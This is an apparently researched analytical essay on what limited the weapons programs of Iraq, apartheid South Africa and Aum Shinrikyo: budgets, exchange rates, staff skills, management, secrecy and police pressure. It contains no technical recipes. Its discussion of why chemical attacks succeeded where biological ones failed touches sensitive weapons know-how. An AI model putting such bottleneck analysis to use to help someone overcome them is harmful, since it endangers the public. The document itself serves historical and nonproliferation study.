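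These forecasts mostly assume that the plants would have performed as designed. A rough calculation gives later dates if the program's earlier delays had continued. Suppose the plan in mid-1988 was to have the material in three years. On Albright's best case, two years still remained in mid-1990, so two years of work had shortened the wait by only one. At that rate Iraq would have had its material in 1994. If the material would really have been ready at the end of 1992, the wait had shortened by only six months, and the same calculation gives 2000. If the real date was the middle of 1993, the wait had not shortened at all. First plans are usually the most optimistic, so later delays might have been smaller. But the forecasts of a bomb by the mid-1990s fit only the early end of this range, and Albright thought technical problems made full output unlikely for many years.

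Hymans is more skeptical. He accepts that a motivated, professional team could probably have produced a bomb with Iraq's equipment within a couple of years, but thinks that by 1991 the actual team was exhausted, cynical and divided. *Hope Won't Stop Bomb*, a reply to his article, argues that dictatorships can push nuclear programs through such problems and that Iraq is not a convincing counterexample. The histories of Pakistan and North Korea are also evidence against Hymans's view, since both countries succeeded after working far longer than Iraq's nine years.

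The last months of the program are better evidence for Hymans's view. After the invasion, Kamil started a crash program to make one weapon from legally bought reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. The leaders wanted the weapon within six months. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Iraq's Rush to Get Nuclear Bomb for Gulf War Disclosed" (1995) gives April 1991 as the target. In autumn 1990, Kamil falsely told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of success. By mid-January 1991, the work was several months behind, and the Iraqi scientists themselves estimated that they could assemble a device no earlier than the end of 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors later found that Iraq had not diverted the fuel.

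This crash program fell behind even though Iraq already had highly enriched uranium and its leader cared intensely about the result. Bad management was not the only cause. *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Hamza, 1998) points out that the embargo of August 1990 cut off imports that the enrichment work needed. Iraq would probably have missed a six-month deadline under any management.

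The war stopped a program that was still making slow progress. The Iraq Survey Group reports that the bombing hit nearly all the key facilities then known and largely destroyed both electromagnetic plants, though it missed the centrifuge sites. Inspectors destroyed most of what was left. Hymans, by contrast, writes that American bombs mostly missed the nuclear sites, and concludes that the program had already collapsed from within.

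Saddam had also started the war himself. Braut-Hegghammer calls the invasion of Kuwait a bad miscalculation. Saddam's officials would not tell him that his bomb was late, and he may not have heard many objections to the invasion either. If so, the war resulted partly from the same weakness that had slowed the program.

### What the inspectors left behind

Inspectors' opinions changed quickly after the war. In July 1991 the leader of one team thought reports of a large stock of bomb material were wrong and Iraq's claim to have about a pound of slightly enriched uranium was closer to the truth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Doubt Iraq Capability to Make Atom Bomb*. Within months, many of them had concluded from the documents and factories they found that Iraq had been close to a bomb.

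By 1994 the inspectors had removed all weapons-usable material from Iraq, but the scientists remained. The CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. It estimated that if sanctions and inspections ended, Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb. Albright thought fissile material bought abroad could cut the time to less than a year. The difference of at least four years roughly measures how much the material mattered once Iraq had trained people.

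The skill did not last without practice, however, even though money kept the scientists in place. Iraq moved many of them into related work, stopped them from leaving the country or their jobs, and gave them large pay raises in the late 1990s. The Iraq Survey Group still found that the program's expertise had decayed, and it found no concerted effort to restart the work.

### The chemical and biological programs

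Iraq's other weapons programs had the same ruler, and by the end of the 1980s Kamil controlled all of them, along with the missile program. But their results were very different from the nuclear program's. Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale against Iran. In January 2003 the head of the UN inspectors told the Security Council that Iraq had still not accounted for bombs containing some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, or for several thousand chemical rockets, according to Scoop's *Security Council Briefed By Chief UN Weapons Experts On First 60 Days*.

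The biological program had results somewhere in between. Iraq admitted producing 8,500 liters of one agent, and inspectors suspected it had made more. It had also tried to prepare 200 biological warheads, the Los Angeles Times reported in 1995. The program did fairly well on quantity, but Iraq is not known to have used these weapons, and the program failed by Ouagrham-Gormley's mass-casualty standard.

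Weak institutions alone cannot explain these differences, since the same government ran all the programs and managed them well enough to make chemical weapons but not a bomb. One reason is that the nuclear program had a much harder task, because it had to build several new industries before it could produce anything. Another may be that Saddam could judge the chemical program without relying on reports, because his army was using the weapons in battle. The nuclear program had nothing to show until the end, so its scientists could promise an unspecified breakthrough for years. If this is right, bad management does the most harm to projects whose progress outsiders cannot see.

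### What was binding, and when

| Period | What happened | Binding | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 to June 1981 | Regime jails leading scientists while the French reactor nears completion | Skilled leadership | Money |
| June 1981 to 1982 | Israel destroys the reactor and nobody will sell another | Foreign supply of nuclear plant | Money |
| 1982 to 1986 | Small research effort without clear goals, during the war with Iran | Planning and priority | Natural uranium; probably money |
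| 1987 to mid-1988 | Missed promises, feuds and a split in the program | Management | Money |
| Mid-1988 to August 1990 | German help arrives; plants run late and purchased material piles up | Experienced engineers and time | Money, purchased equipment |
| August 1990 to January 1991 | Embargo and a crash program that falls behind | Time, management and imports | Money |

The entries for 1982 to 1986 are the least certain, because nobody has published annual budgets and the war with Iran may have constrained the program in ways that the totals don't show. The evidence for the last two rows is better. From 1988 Iraq was buying equipment faster than its staff could use it, and after August 1990 the embargo kept it from buying much of what it still needed.

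At the Vienna seminar, Braut-Hegghammer said the Iraqi and Libyan programs failed mainly because neither Saddam nor Gaddafi made the bomb his top priority. For Iraq, that is plausible during the war with Iran but less so in late 1990, when Saddam badly wanted a weapon. By then the program needed years of undisturbed work, and neither his attention nor his money could compress that work into six months.

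## South Africa: how cheap the success was

South Africa's program is the usual evidence that a bomb need not cost much. The standard figure, which Waldo Stumpf gave at a conference, is less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million (Stumpf 1995). Stumpf ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons. He contrasted the total with Iraq's far larger spending. By his figure, South Africa got six nuclear devices for about a fifteenth of the $3 billion or more that Iraq spent without getting any.

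Nobody seriously doubts that South Africa built the devices. IAEA inspectors visited the sites in 1993 and confirmed the country's account of building and dismantling them. The cost is less certain, because Stumpf converted rand into dollars at the 1995 rate, long after the money was spent, and a ten-year total leaves out much of what the country had invested before it decided to build a weapon.

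### The bombs and the uranium

The best account of the weapons work alone is a 1994 report by David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, based largely on interviews with South African officials. In 1979 the government moved the job of building the devices from its civilian atomic energy board to Armscor, the state arms company, which opened a factory near Pretoria in 1981. Armscor spent about 10 million rand a year on the work in the early 1980s and 20 to 25 million a year at the end. About 100 people worked there at first, only 20 of whom built the devices. By 1989 the staff had grown to 300, and about half worked directly on weapons. At its peak the program could make one or two devices a year.

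*South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999), a chronology drawn from published sources, gives higher staff numbers, with about 1,000 people over the life of the program and 400 at its height. These may include people at more sites. Even these numbers are far below the several thousand who worked on Iraq's bomb, although the Iraqi count includes enrichment staff and the South African one probably doesn't.

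Albright's budget figures imply a total of about 200 million rand. If Armscor's spending rose steadily from 10 million in 1980 to about 22 million in 1989, it came to 160 million over the ten years. A new complex and improvements to the old factory cost another 36 million. Even if Armscor had spent 25 million every year, the total would have been only 286 million.

Stumpf's figure of 680 million rand is much larger. He doesn't say what it covers, but the extra 400 million rand or more was most likely for enriched uranium. If so, enrichment took roughly 70 percent of the money, and at least about 58 percent. The Manhattan Project's share was about 80 percent.

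The calculation assumes that Stumpf added up each year's spending without adjusting for inflation. If he first converted it to 1995 prices, the weapons work alone could account for most of his total, because South African prices rose several-fold between the early 1980s and 1995. The full cost, including enrichment, would then be well above 680 million.

Other evidence also suggests that the uranium was the expensive part. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, writes that the enrichment process was inefficient and used a lot of electricity, and that the enriched uranium was extremely expensive. South Africa developed its own process because no other country would sell it the technology. Export controls therefore made fissile material more expensive for South Africa but did not stop it from producing the material.

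It is hard to say how much of the cost of enrichment should be attributed to the bomb. The pilot plant also made fuel for a research reactor, after the United States stopped supplying it, and trial fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town. South African engineers also used the plant as a test bed for a much larger civilian plant, which began full production in 1988 and closed in 1995 because it cost too much to run. Counting the pilot plant's full cost as weapons spending therefore overstates the cost of the bomb a little. Leaving out the larger plant is reasonable, though the two plants shared some staff and expertise.

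### Rand into dollars

Albright also converted his figures at the rate of the mid-1990s, when a dollar bought about 3.4 rand. But the rand was worth about a dollar in the early 1980s. It fell steeply in 1984 and 1985, and by 1989 it was worth less than 40 cents. The last column below uses the approximate average exchange rate for each year in which South Africa spent the money.

| Spending | Rand | Dollars at the mid-1990s rate | Dollars at the rate of the time |
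|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons budget, one year in the early 1980s | 10 million | 2.9 million | About 10 million |
| Weapons budget, one year at the end | 20–25 million | 5.9–7.4 million | About 8–10 million |
| New complex and factory improvements, late 1980s | 36 million | About 10 million | About 16 million |
| Whole program (Stumpf) | Under 680 million | About 200 million | About 500 million |

The last figure assumes even spending from 1980 to 1989. If much of the money was spent building the enrichment plant in the 1970s, when a rand was worth more than a dollar, the total could approach $800 million. If most of it was spent after 1985, the total would be nearer $300 million. On the middle estimate, South Africa spent about a sixth as much as Iraq, rather than a fifteenth, which is still cheap for a program that succeeded.

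With the correction, the weapons budget hardly changed in dollars over time, although it more than doubled in rand. It also grew little after adjusting for South African inflation, which ran at about 15 percent a year in the 1980s. Armscor seems to have tripled its staff on a budget that stayed about the same in real terms, which makes Kelley's judgment that it was probably severely underfunded more believable.

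All these numbers come from people who worked for the organizations that spent the money and had some interest in presenting the program as small and orderly. Outsiders can't easily check them. By March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the weapons, officials had shredded most of the classified documents. The IAEA then lost nearly all the daily records of its visits, according to Kelley, who took part in them and had to reconstruct much of the story from memory.

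### What came before 1974

South Africa had a nuclear establishment long before it had a weapons program. It set up its Atomic Energy Board in 1948 to oversee uranium mining and trade, according to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*. Its mines produced uranium largely as a by-product of other minerals. In 1957 South Africa signed a 50-year nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, which led to the delivery of a research reactor and its fuel in 1965. The board sent staff to Europe and the United States for training through the 1950s and 1960s. Albright thinks this foundation was undoubtedly important for the weapons that followed.

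The enrichment work was also well under way. It began in secret in a small warehouse in central Pretoria and had succeeded on a laboratory scale by the end of 1967. The government approved a pilot plant in 1969 and began building it in 1971. The plant produced its first small quantity of highly enriched uranium in January 1978, after what Albright describes as years of trial and error. Staff learned by practice, mostly with their own equipment, and had begun long before anybody needed the uranium for a bomb.

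The Atomic Energy Board at first worked on plutonium as well as enrichment, and built its own small reactor with American materials. It gave up the plutonium work in 1969, partly because that work was draining resources from enrichment. A richer program might have pursued both, but Iraq's experience with parallel methods suggests that South Africa lost little by choosing one.

Foreign suppliers remained useful after the friendly agreements ended. Through secret networks, South Africa bought instruments, valves, machine tools and furnaces, along with small amounts of uranium from France. Most of the equipment was not on any nuclear export control list, though selling it broke the sanctions against apartheid. When staff could not buy a part for the enrichment plant, they eventually worked out their own solution. Albright judges that South Africa depended less on imports than Iraq or Pakistan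 did. He also thinks Israel, with which South Africa had a long and secret arms relationship, probably gave little help with weapon design.

Hymans counts five years for South Africa's project, which leaves out most of this history. He starts in 1974, when Prime Minister John Vorster approved developing a nuclear explosive and a test site, and stops in 1979, when the first device received its uranium. South African officials disagree on the starting date. De Klerk said 1974, while Stumpf says the work was officially for peaceful uses, such as mining and construction, until 1977. Armscor officials date the change to October 1978, and an American intelligence report from 1983 puts the start of the weapons program in 1973.

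The end date is just as open to dispute. The 1979 device was meant for an underground demonstration, and no aircraft could have delivered it. Armscor later said there was no adequate assurance that it would go off as intended, or that it would not go off by accident. Armscor finished its own first device in 1982, but Albright says it did not complete one that met its full standards until August 1987. Kelley dates the first fully finished weapon to June 1988.

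| Counting from | To the first device with its uranium (1979) | To Armscor's first device (1982) | To the first device that met Armscor's standards (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the pilot enrichment plant (1969) | 10 years | 13 years | 18 years |
| Approval of research on explosives (1971) | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| Vorster's approval (1974) | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Official change to military purposes, by Stumpf's date (1977) | 2 | 5 | 10 |

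South Africa's program was either faster than the Manhattan Project or as slow as Pakistan's, depending on which dates are used to measure it. Hymans applies one rule to every country, which is fair for his purpose, but the rule starts counting after South Africa had already done much of the slowest work. A government that began in 1974 with South Africa's later budget but none of its laboratories would have had no reason to expect a device by 1979.

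### What more money would have changed

As far as the evidence shows, lack of funds did not delay South Africa's first success. Albright writes that the pilot plant was vital to the program, so the government gave it enough money to overcome its difficulties. In August 1979 a chemical accident shut the plant down, and it produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981, but the government kept funding it throughout. South Africa could afford this setback, but it could not afford to fund several routes at once, as the United States had.

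In September 1985 President P. W. Botha's government limited the program to seven devices and stopped work on plutonium weapons and on producing tritium, which is used to increase the power of a nuclear explosion. An official of the Atomic Energy Corporation told Albright that Botha had recognized that costs could rise significantly. This is plausible because South Africa had suspended repayments on much of its foreign debt at the start of that month, and the rand had lost about half its value since early 1984.

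In July 1979, a committee that Botha had created recommended building seven weapons, according to Barletta and Ellington. Stumpf says that the 1985 review reconfirmed that number. The review therefore cut no weapons from the plan, so the limit of seven does not show that money restricted the size of the arsenal.

The plan was small because the government wanted the weapons for a political bluff, which needed only a handful of devices. If Soviet-backed forces threatened South Africa's territory, the government would first hint at its capability to Western governments. If they did not step in, it would announce the capability or demonstrate it with an underground test. The armed forces had no use for more weapons, according to Kelley, and seem to have resented the expense of those they got.

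By 1985 the expensive steps were also done. The enrichment plant was running, and it kept producing until the end of the decade despite the limit of seven devices. By the end of the program Armscor could have made such devices routinely. An eighth would probably have cost little more than another year of work at existing facilities, so cost alone does not explain well why the program stopped at seven.

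Money did limit the more ambitious work. In the late 1980s Armscor was studying a more advanced kind of weapon, which could have made the same stock of uranium go twice as far. Testing it safely and in secret would have needed a closed building costing about 12 million rand, or half a year's budget. An Armscor official told Albright that this was a considerable sum for the program, perhaps a prohibitive one. But other reasons for the slow pace were at least as strong. A decision on the advanced weapon was still ten years away, and the government had found 36 million rand for new buildings after the 1985 cutback, so it could spend where it wanted to.

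Whether money also slowed the ordinary weapons depends on whether Stumpf's or Kelley's account is right. Stumpf says South Africa built devices at an orderly pace of less than one a year, which matched the enrichment plant's output. If so, fissile material set the pace, and a larger plant would have given South Africa its weapons sooner. Kelley says the factory was slow even though its uranium supply was growing. He dates most of the usable weapons to 1988 and 1989, after a serious safety defect had left the armed forces with no usable weapons from 1982 to 1988.

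Stumpf's own chronology supports Kelley's account. From June to December 1986 the enrichment plant made power-station fuel instead of weapons material, which would have been an odd choice if the bomb factory had been waiting for uranium. Albright, too, traces the delay to the factory, where Armscor's engineers set very strict standards for safety and reliability. Secrecy also forced them to make many items that an ordinary company would have bought. Redesigning and retesting took years.

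More money would have eased some of this, but probably not the shortage of people who understood the physics. Armscor's staff were mechanical and aerospace engineers. The atomic energy scientists who had designed the original device had no part in the factory, and many became discouraged and left the program. The security rules admitted only native-born South Africans with no other citizenship, so Armscor could not have hired foreign specialists as Iraq did, whatever it offered to pay.

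### Kelley's comparison with Iraq

Kelley, an engineer from the American weapons laboratories, joined the inspections in Iraq in 1991. Two years later he was the only member of the IAEA's team in South Africa with the clearance to examine the weapon designs. He compared the two programs in a 1996 article subtitled "The importance of management" and returned to the comparison in 2020. He writes that South Africa achieved "far more with its meagre resources" than Iraq did with its oil income, and he credits South Africa's engineers with skill in running a program on little money.

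His longer account is more critical of the managers. He describes a program without clear goals, in which scientists, engineers and soldiers worked at cross purposes. The armed forces did not specify how powerful the weapons should be. The civilian scientists prepared a test site so carelessly that a Soviet satellite spotted it in 1977, and the embarrassment led the government to hand the work to Armscor. A South African colleague told Kelley that they built the weapons "because they could". So good management can't fully explain South Africa's success, unless "good" only means better than Iraq's.

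Armscor inspected the device it inherited from the atomic energy scientists, declared it below standard and explained why, whereas Iraqi officials hid their delays from Saddam. South African officials could apparently admit that an earlier success was not good enough, and Armscor acted as a check on the scientists. The check added years to the program, but it also meant that the government knew what it had.

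South Africa was also luckier, which weakens any comparison based on management. Iraq lost a reactor to an air strike and then its whole program to a war. Nobody bombed South Africa's facilities, and its program had 15 years, even by Hymans's dating, before its own government closed it. Moscow may have considered a strike. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union, said a Russian had told him that Moscow raised the possibility of attacking the enrichment plant with Washington in 1976 and that the Americans rejected it, though this account is secondhand.

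The two governments also took on tasks of different sizes. Iraq began its enrichment program from a low base in 1982 and was soon under pressure to produce weapons by a set date, while South Africa spent the 1960s learning to enrich uranium without a deadline. Kelley's comparison is good evidence against the idea that a large budget can make up for poor organization, but it can't show how much of South Africa's advantage came from organization and how much from starting early.

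### The chemical and biological program

Not all South African weapons work was well organized. In the 1980s the armed forces started a secret chemical and biological program, which failed by Ouagrham-Gormley's mass-casualty standard. According to Philip Egert's review of her book, in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, she found that leaders in both South Africa and Iraq chose staff for loyalty more than for competence and arranged the work to avoid detection, which harmed the science. Secrecy also made such programs more expensive.

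Hymans objects that South Africa's program met its own narrow aims. In 1998 the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era crimes, heard testimony that the program had supplied poisons for use against individual opponents. Supplying them takes much less money, skill and equipment than arming a military force. Judged by that purpose, the program failed less completely than Ouagrham-Gormley's standard suggests.

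The same modesty helped keep the nuclear program cheap. NTI lists simple, low-cost designs among the reasons for its success, along with trained staff and an established arms industry. Armscor officials told Albright that a weapon's explosive power hardly mattered if its purpose was to prove that South Africa had one. They could therefore skip the testing and development that a military customer would have demanded. An army planning to use the weapons in a war would have wanted more of them, with known effects, and South Africa would then have had to pay for much of the work that Botha stopped in 1985.

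## Aum Shinrikyo: one source of money, different results

Iraq and South Africa differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference mattered most. Aum Shinrikyo allows a closer comparison because the group pursued three kinds of weapon between about 1990 and 1995 under the same leader and with the same source of money. Only its chemical weapons are known to have killed anyone.

Shoko Asahara started Aum Shinrikyo in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara first predicted an apocalypse, later taught that only his followers would survive it, and finally decided to bring it about. Bleek thinks the turning point was Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia.

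### How rich the cult was

Japanese officials put the cult's assets at over 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion, according to *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a statement by the staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The cult taught committed members to hand over everything they owned. It also ran computer shops and noodle restaurants, and sold Asahara's bath water at $20 a bottle. One community paid it $9.2 million to leave.

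Other estimates of the cult's wealth range from just over $150 million to $1.5 billion. The lowest, from Crime Library's popular account *FALSE PROPHET*, excludes about $33 million a year in income. History of War's *Aum Shinrikyo Cult/Terrorist Organisation* gives $300 million to $1 billion. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, attributes the highest to one of the cult's own leaders, who may have been boasting.

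Part of the gap comes from dates and definitions. The low figure seems to describe the cult a year or two before its last and richest period. Much of its wealth was in land, which was losing value in Japan at the time, so the total depended on the date and method of valuation. Turnover is also easy to mistake for wealth. Japanese newspapers reported that the cult had paid foreign companies more than $400 million in three years, but about $300 million of that went to a Taiwanese supplier of computers and parts. A retailer can handle such sums and keep little of them.

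Nobody has published accounts of the weapons spending, so the earlier estimates of tens of millions of dollars for the chemical program and millions for the biological one are rough. The only specific figure, $10 million for the main chemical plant, comes from Crime Library and deserves little weight. If all the weapons work cost $50 million, that was 5 percent of the cult's wealth as estimated by the Japanese government, and a third of the lowest estimate. By either estimate, Asahara could have spent more.

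The comparison is imperfect because the chemical program probably got more money than the biological one and the two had different staff. But they had the same leader and the same secrecy, faced the same police and drew on the same cash reserves, which is more than any two national programs have in common.

### Three outcomes

The cult tried to attack people in and around Tokyo with biological weapons several times between 1990 and 1995. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a 2025 paper on another sect, counts ten failed attempts. Olson found no reported injuries from any of them, though he acknowledges that doctors might have missed some casualties or blamed them on other causes.

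Cult members used chemical weapons in two mass attacks and at least one murder, of a man in Osaka in December 1994. In June 1994 the cult released a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto, near the home of three judges hearing a land dispute against it. The judges survived, but seven other people died soon afterwards and an eighth died in 2008. In March 1995 the cult attacked five trains on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 to 14 people. The counts vary partly because some include people who later died of their injuries. The two mass attacks together killed between 19 and 22 people.

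Olson reports just under 3,800 people injured in Tokyo, nearly 1,000 of whom needed hospital care. Other counts of the injured exceed 6,000. The cult had wanted far more deaths. It meant its plant to produce on nearly a military scale, and Olson thinks the aim in Tokyo was to kill as many police officers as possible.

The nuclear effort hardly got started. The cult bought land in Australia, where it hoped to find uranium. The Los Angeles Times article *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told* reports that Senate investigators found it had also looked for weapons of mass destruction in Russia. One senior member reportedly went there eight times in 1994 with $15 million to spend on a bomb, but found no seller. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) treats the nuclear and chemical work as two complex engineering efforts, but only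 the chemical one produced anything.

The cult's $1 billion was about twice what South Africa spent on its whole nuclear program at the exchange rates of the time. But South Africa also had uranium mines, a state arms company and experienced scientists, which Aum lacked and couldn't buy. The comparison is still a slightly unfair test of whether money was the binding constraint, because the cult never tried to spend $1 billion on a bomb, and nobody knows what an offer of that size would have brought.

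| Program | What the money bought | What was missing | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | A plant, equipment, and laboratories that attracted a trained chemist | Experienced plant engineers and time | 19 to 22 deaths in two mass attacks, and at least one murder |
| Biological | Buildings, large production equipment, vehicles | Practiced staff and honest testing | No known deaths |
| Nuclear | Land in Australia, travel and contacts in Russia | Fissile material, or anyone willing to sell it | Nothing |

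### Interviews on death row

The most detailed account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study. From 2008 the Japanese authorities let his team interview senior members of the cult in a Tokyo prison, according to Fox News. Some of the prisoners were on death row. The team also corresponded with former leaders. A second edition (2012) added new analysis.

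Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, says nobody seems to have questioned these people closely about the biological program before. Japanese investigators had cared more about the chemical program because it had killed people.

Prisoners recalling events from thirteen to eighteen years earlier can misremember them, and some may have wanted to look less guilty or more competent than they were. Danzig and colleagues warn that even in hindsight their reconstruction has gaps and uncertainties. They add that an intelligence agency watching at the time would have found the cult's capabilities much harder to judge, and that even correct information would probably have misled the agency.

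### Why chemistry went better than biology

At the study's launch, Danzig attributed the difference between the programs mainly to the kind of skill each needed. He said biological work takes "a hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the launch, adds that the equipment for the chemical work was available on the open market. In the terms used earlier, the chemists could rely mostly on explicit knowledge, while the biologists needed tacit knowledge they lacked.

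Some scholars think this contrast is too sharp. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on synthetic biology, cites the view that all scientific research depends on tacit knowledge, and notes Collins's finding that even using a bread machine, which comes with instructions, involves it.

The objection is right, but Danzig's condition, "appropriately trained", largely answers it. Chemists acquire practical skill as students, and Aum recruited people who already had it. Its chief chemist held a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university. Money helped to recruit him by paying for those facilities, but his university had already spent years training him. The biological program needed practical skill too, but its head had done doctoral research in a neighboring field and had little practice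 in the kind of work he was supposed to run.

Aum could afford to make biological material in bulk, and did so before showing that any of it worked. Danzig and colleagues estimate that one phase of the program produced about 450 metric tons of liquid. Tests on animals showed no effect, and a member who fell into a tank and nearly drowned showed no sign of illness. The cult used the liquid in attacks anyway. A larger budget would have paid for more of the same ineffective liquid.

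Bleek calls the failure of Aum's biological program "over determined", because the program lacked several things, each of which would have been enough to stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack requires four separate steps and a group has a one in five chance at each. It will succeed about once in 625 attempts. If somebody solves one step for the group, its odds improve to one in 125, and it will still almost certainly fail. No single input is the binding constraint in such a program, since more of any one input changes very little on its own. It is therefore risky to blame Aum's failure on one cause, such as missing skill, poor equipment or bad management.

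### Loyalty, secrecy and the leader

Danzig and colleagues found that the leadership group did most of the key work itself. About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle also carried out the killings. The wider membership included a physicist, a heart specialist and an engineer from the Japanese space program, and the cult's science ministry reportedly had more than 300 people. Ordinary members helped staff the production sites, often without knowing what they were making.

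Trusting only the inner circle kept the programs secret but also cut them off from people with the right skills. The Glasgow physicists in Collins's study fixed their problem by inviting a man from Moscow to visit. Aum couldn't invite a specialist without revealing what it wanted, and Bleek reports that fear of being traced also kept it from obtaining some materials through ordinary channels. A legitimate company with the same money could have advertised for the missing experts and probably hired them within months. Secrecy made it harder for Aum to buy skills and impossible to buy some of them.

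Olson writes that the cult was well financed but not very successful at recruiting biological scientists. It also failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers in the autumn of 1994, when it was trying to restart production after an accident had shut its plant. By then it had spent as much as $12 million on payoffs to well-placed Russian officials, who gave it quick access to office buildings and dormitories around the country. Aum was as able as any rich buyer to test the fear that Soviet weapons scientists would sell their services after 1991, because it had money, followers in Russia and friends in high office.

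Asahara's authority made it easy to start and fund a program. Danzig and colleagues conclude that it also gave control of money and staff to people who were badly placed to judge the work. His lieutenants exaggerated their projects' progress to please him, as Saddam Hussein's officials did in Iraq.

Asahara kept changing his mind. Bleek says the cult's return to biological weapons in 1992 seems to have come from Asahara's whims more than from any outside event. The cult also pursued plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, sent members to Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's notes on earthquake machines, and tried to manufacture assault rifles. After the biological failures, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

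Bad management made all of Aum's work slower and more wasteful, which fits Ouagrham-Gormley's theory that organization matters more than budgets in biological programs. But bad management cannot by itself explain why the chemical program got further than the biological one. The chemical program had the same leader, and the same inner circle guarded its secrets, yet it killed people. The better explanation is that the chemical work needed less from managers because the trained people already knew most of what to do.

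### Police and time

The Japanese police were "remarkably lax", in the words of the study, and the law also limited them. According to the columnist David Ignatius, quoted in Wittes (2011), *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, the police had evidence that the cult was making chemical weapons but couldn't prosecute because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas.

Aum's fear of the police delayed its weapons work considerably. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three of its leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The police did not know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on that land, but Aum's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled both the chemical and the biological facilities. They did not restart the biological work until 1992, so the arrests interrupted a five-year effort for more than a year. Danzig called paranoia "an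 important disruptive factor" in such programs.

The Tokyo attack was also a response to the police. Senate staff learned that soldiers who belonged to the cult had warned it of a police raid planned for March 20, 1995, and the cult attacked the subway that morning. Its main plant had been out of service since the accident the previous summer. Police postponed the raid because of the attack, but within 48 hours they were searching the cult's buildings across the country. They arrested more than 200 key members in the following weeks.

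As a rule of thumb, Danzig and colleagues say terrorists need days for conventional bombs, weeks for chemical weapons, months for biological ones and years for nuclear ones. The order is more useful than the times, since Aum needed years to kill anyone with a chemical weapon and its biological program had killed nobody after five years of intermittent work. A group that the police might discover at any moment has the best chance with the weapon that takes the least time, however much money it has.

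### Two lessons from the same case

In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) notes that the cult had impressive resources, dedicated people and strong motivation, yet failed to build a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties. He argues that this suggests such weapons are much harder to make than many had claimed. Bleek agrees that the case shows bioterrorism is harder than popular accounts suggest, but he thinks the cult's bungling contributed about as much to the failure as the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might make fewer mistakes.

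Danzig and colleagues drew a more worrying lesson from much the same facts. They were struck by how often the cult tried again after failing. Danzig compared this to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded. On this view, a failed attempt is a warning, because a group that keeps trying may succeed. They also judged the chemical program more capable than it appeared from the Tokyo attack.

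A group with a 26 percent chance of success at each attempt would still fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty, so the cult's ten failures do not by themselves prove that the task was close to impossible. But this calculation assumes that the attempts were independent, and the cult repeated the same basic mistakes. Its tenth attempt was probably not much more likely to work than its first.

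The two lessons fit different programs. In the chemical program, the cult was learning but had little time. It went from failed assassinations to two mass attacks, and its plant might have returned to production if the police had stayed away. It is hard to find any learning in the biological program. When its second approach failed in 1993, the cult went back to the first one and failed again. Olson adds that another attempt, planned for the subway just before the Tokyo attack, failed because the member preparing it chose to leave the devices empty. This is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that members showed no evident resistance to using such weapons, and it suggests that a secret program can also fail because a member decides not to carry out an attack.

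Most officials at the time were worried. *Globally Aum* (Reader 2012), a study of the cult's effect on counterterrorism, describes how American policymakers treated the Tokyo attack as the start of a new era. Senator William Roth told a hearing that year that science fiction had become reality, and the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator expected more such attacks. A few scholars disagreed. David Rapoport called the claim that terrorism had crossed a threshold wildly inaccurate and the spending that followed wasteful. Specialists later debated whether the focus on exotic weapons had led the United States to neglect conventional attacks before September 2001.

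### The case in 2026

In CTC Sentinel (2026), a West Point counterterrorism journal, Peter Bergen points out that Aum recruited scientists, had access to hundreds of millions of dollars and attacked a crowded, enclosed subway, but killed 13 people there. He concludes that groups like this can cause mass disruption but have not built true weapons of mass destruction.

Bergen's figure is right, but it is a poor measure of what the cult could do. It comes from an attack timed to a police raid, while the main plant was idle, and it leaves out the deaths at Matsumoto. It also reflects the chemical program more than the others.

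Two of his other examples are stronger evidence about money. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at its height taxed a population larger than New York City's. It produced only crude chemical weapons, even though it controlled territory and did not have to hide from the local police as Aum did. In 2001, letters carrying a biological agent killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a researcher at a government laboratory had sent them alone. He had no organization or fortune, but he had years of practice and access to the material, and he killed more people with a biological weapon than Aum did with its millions.

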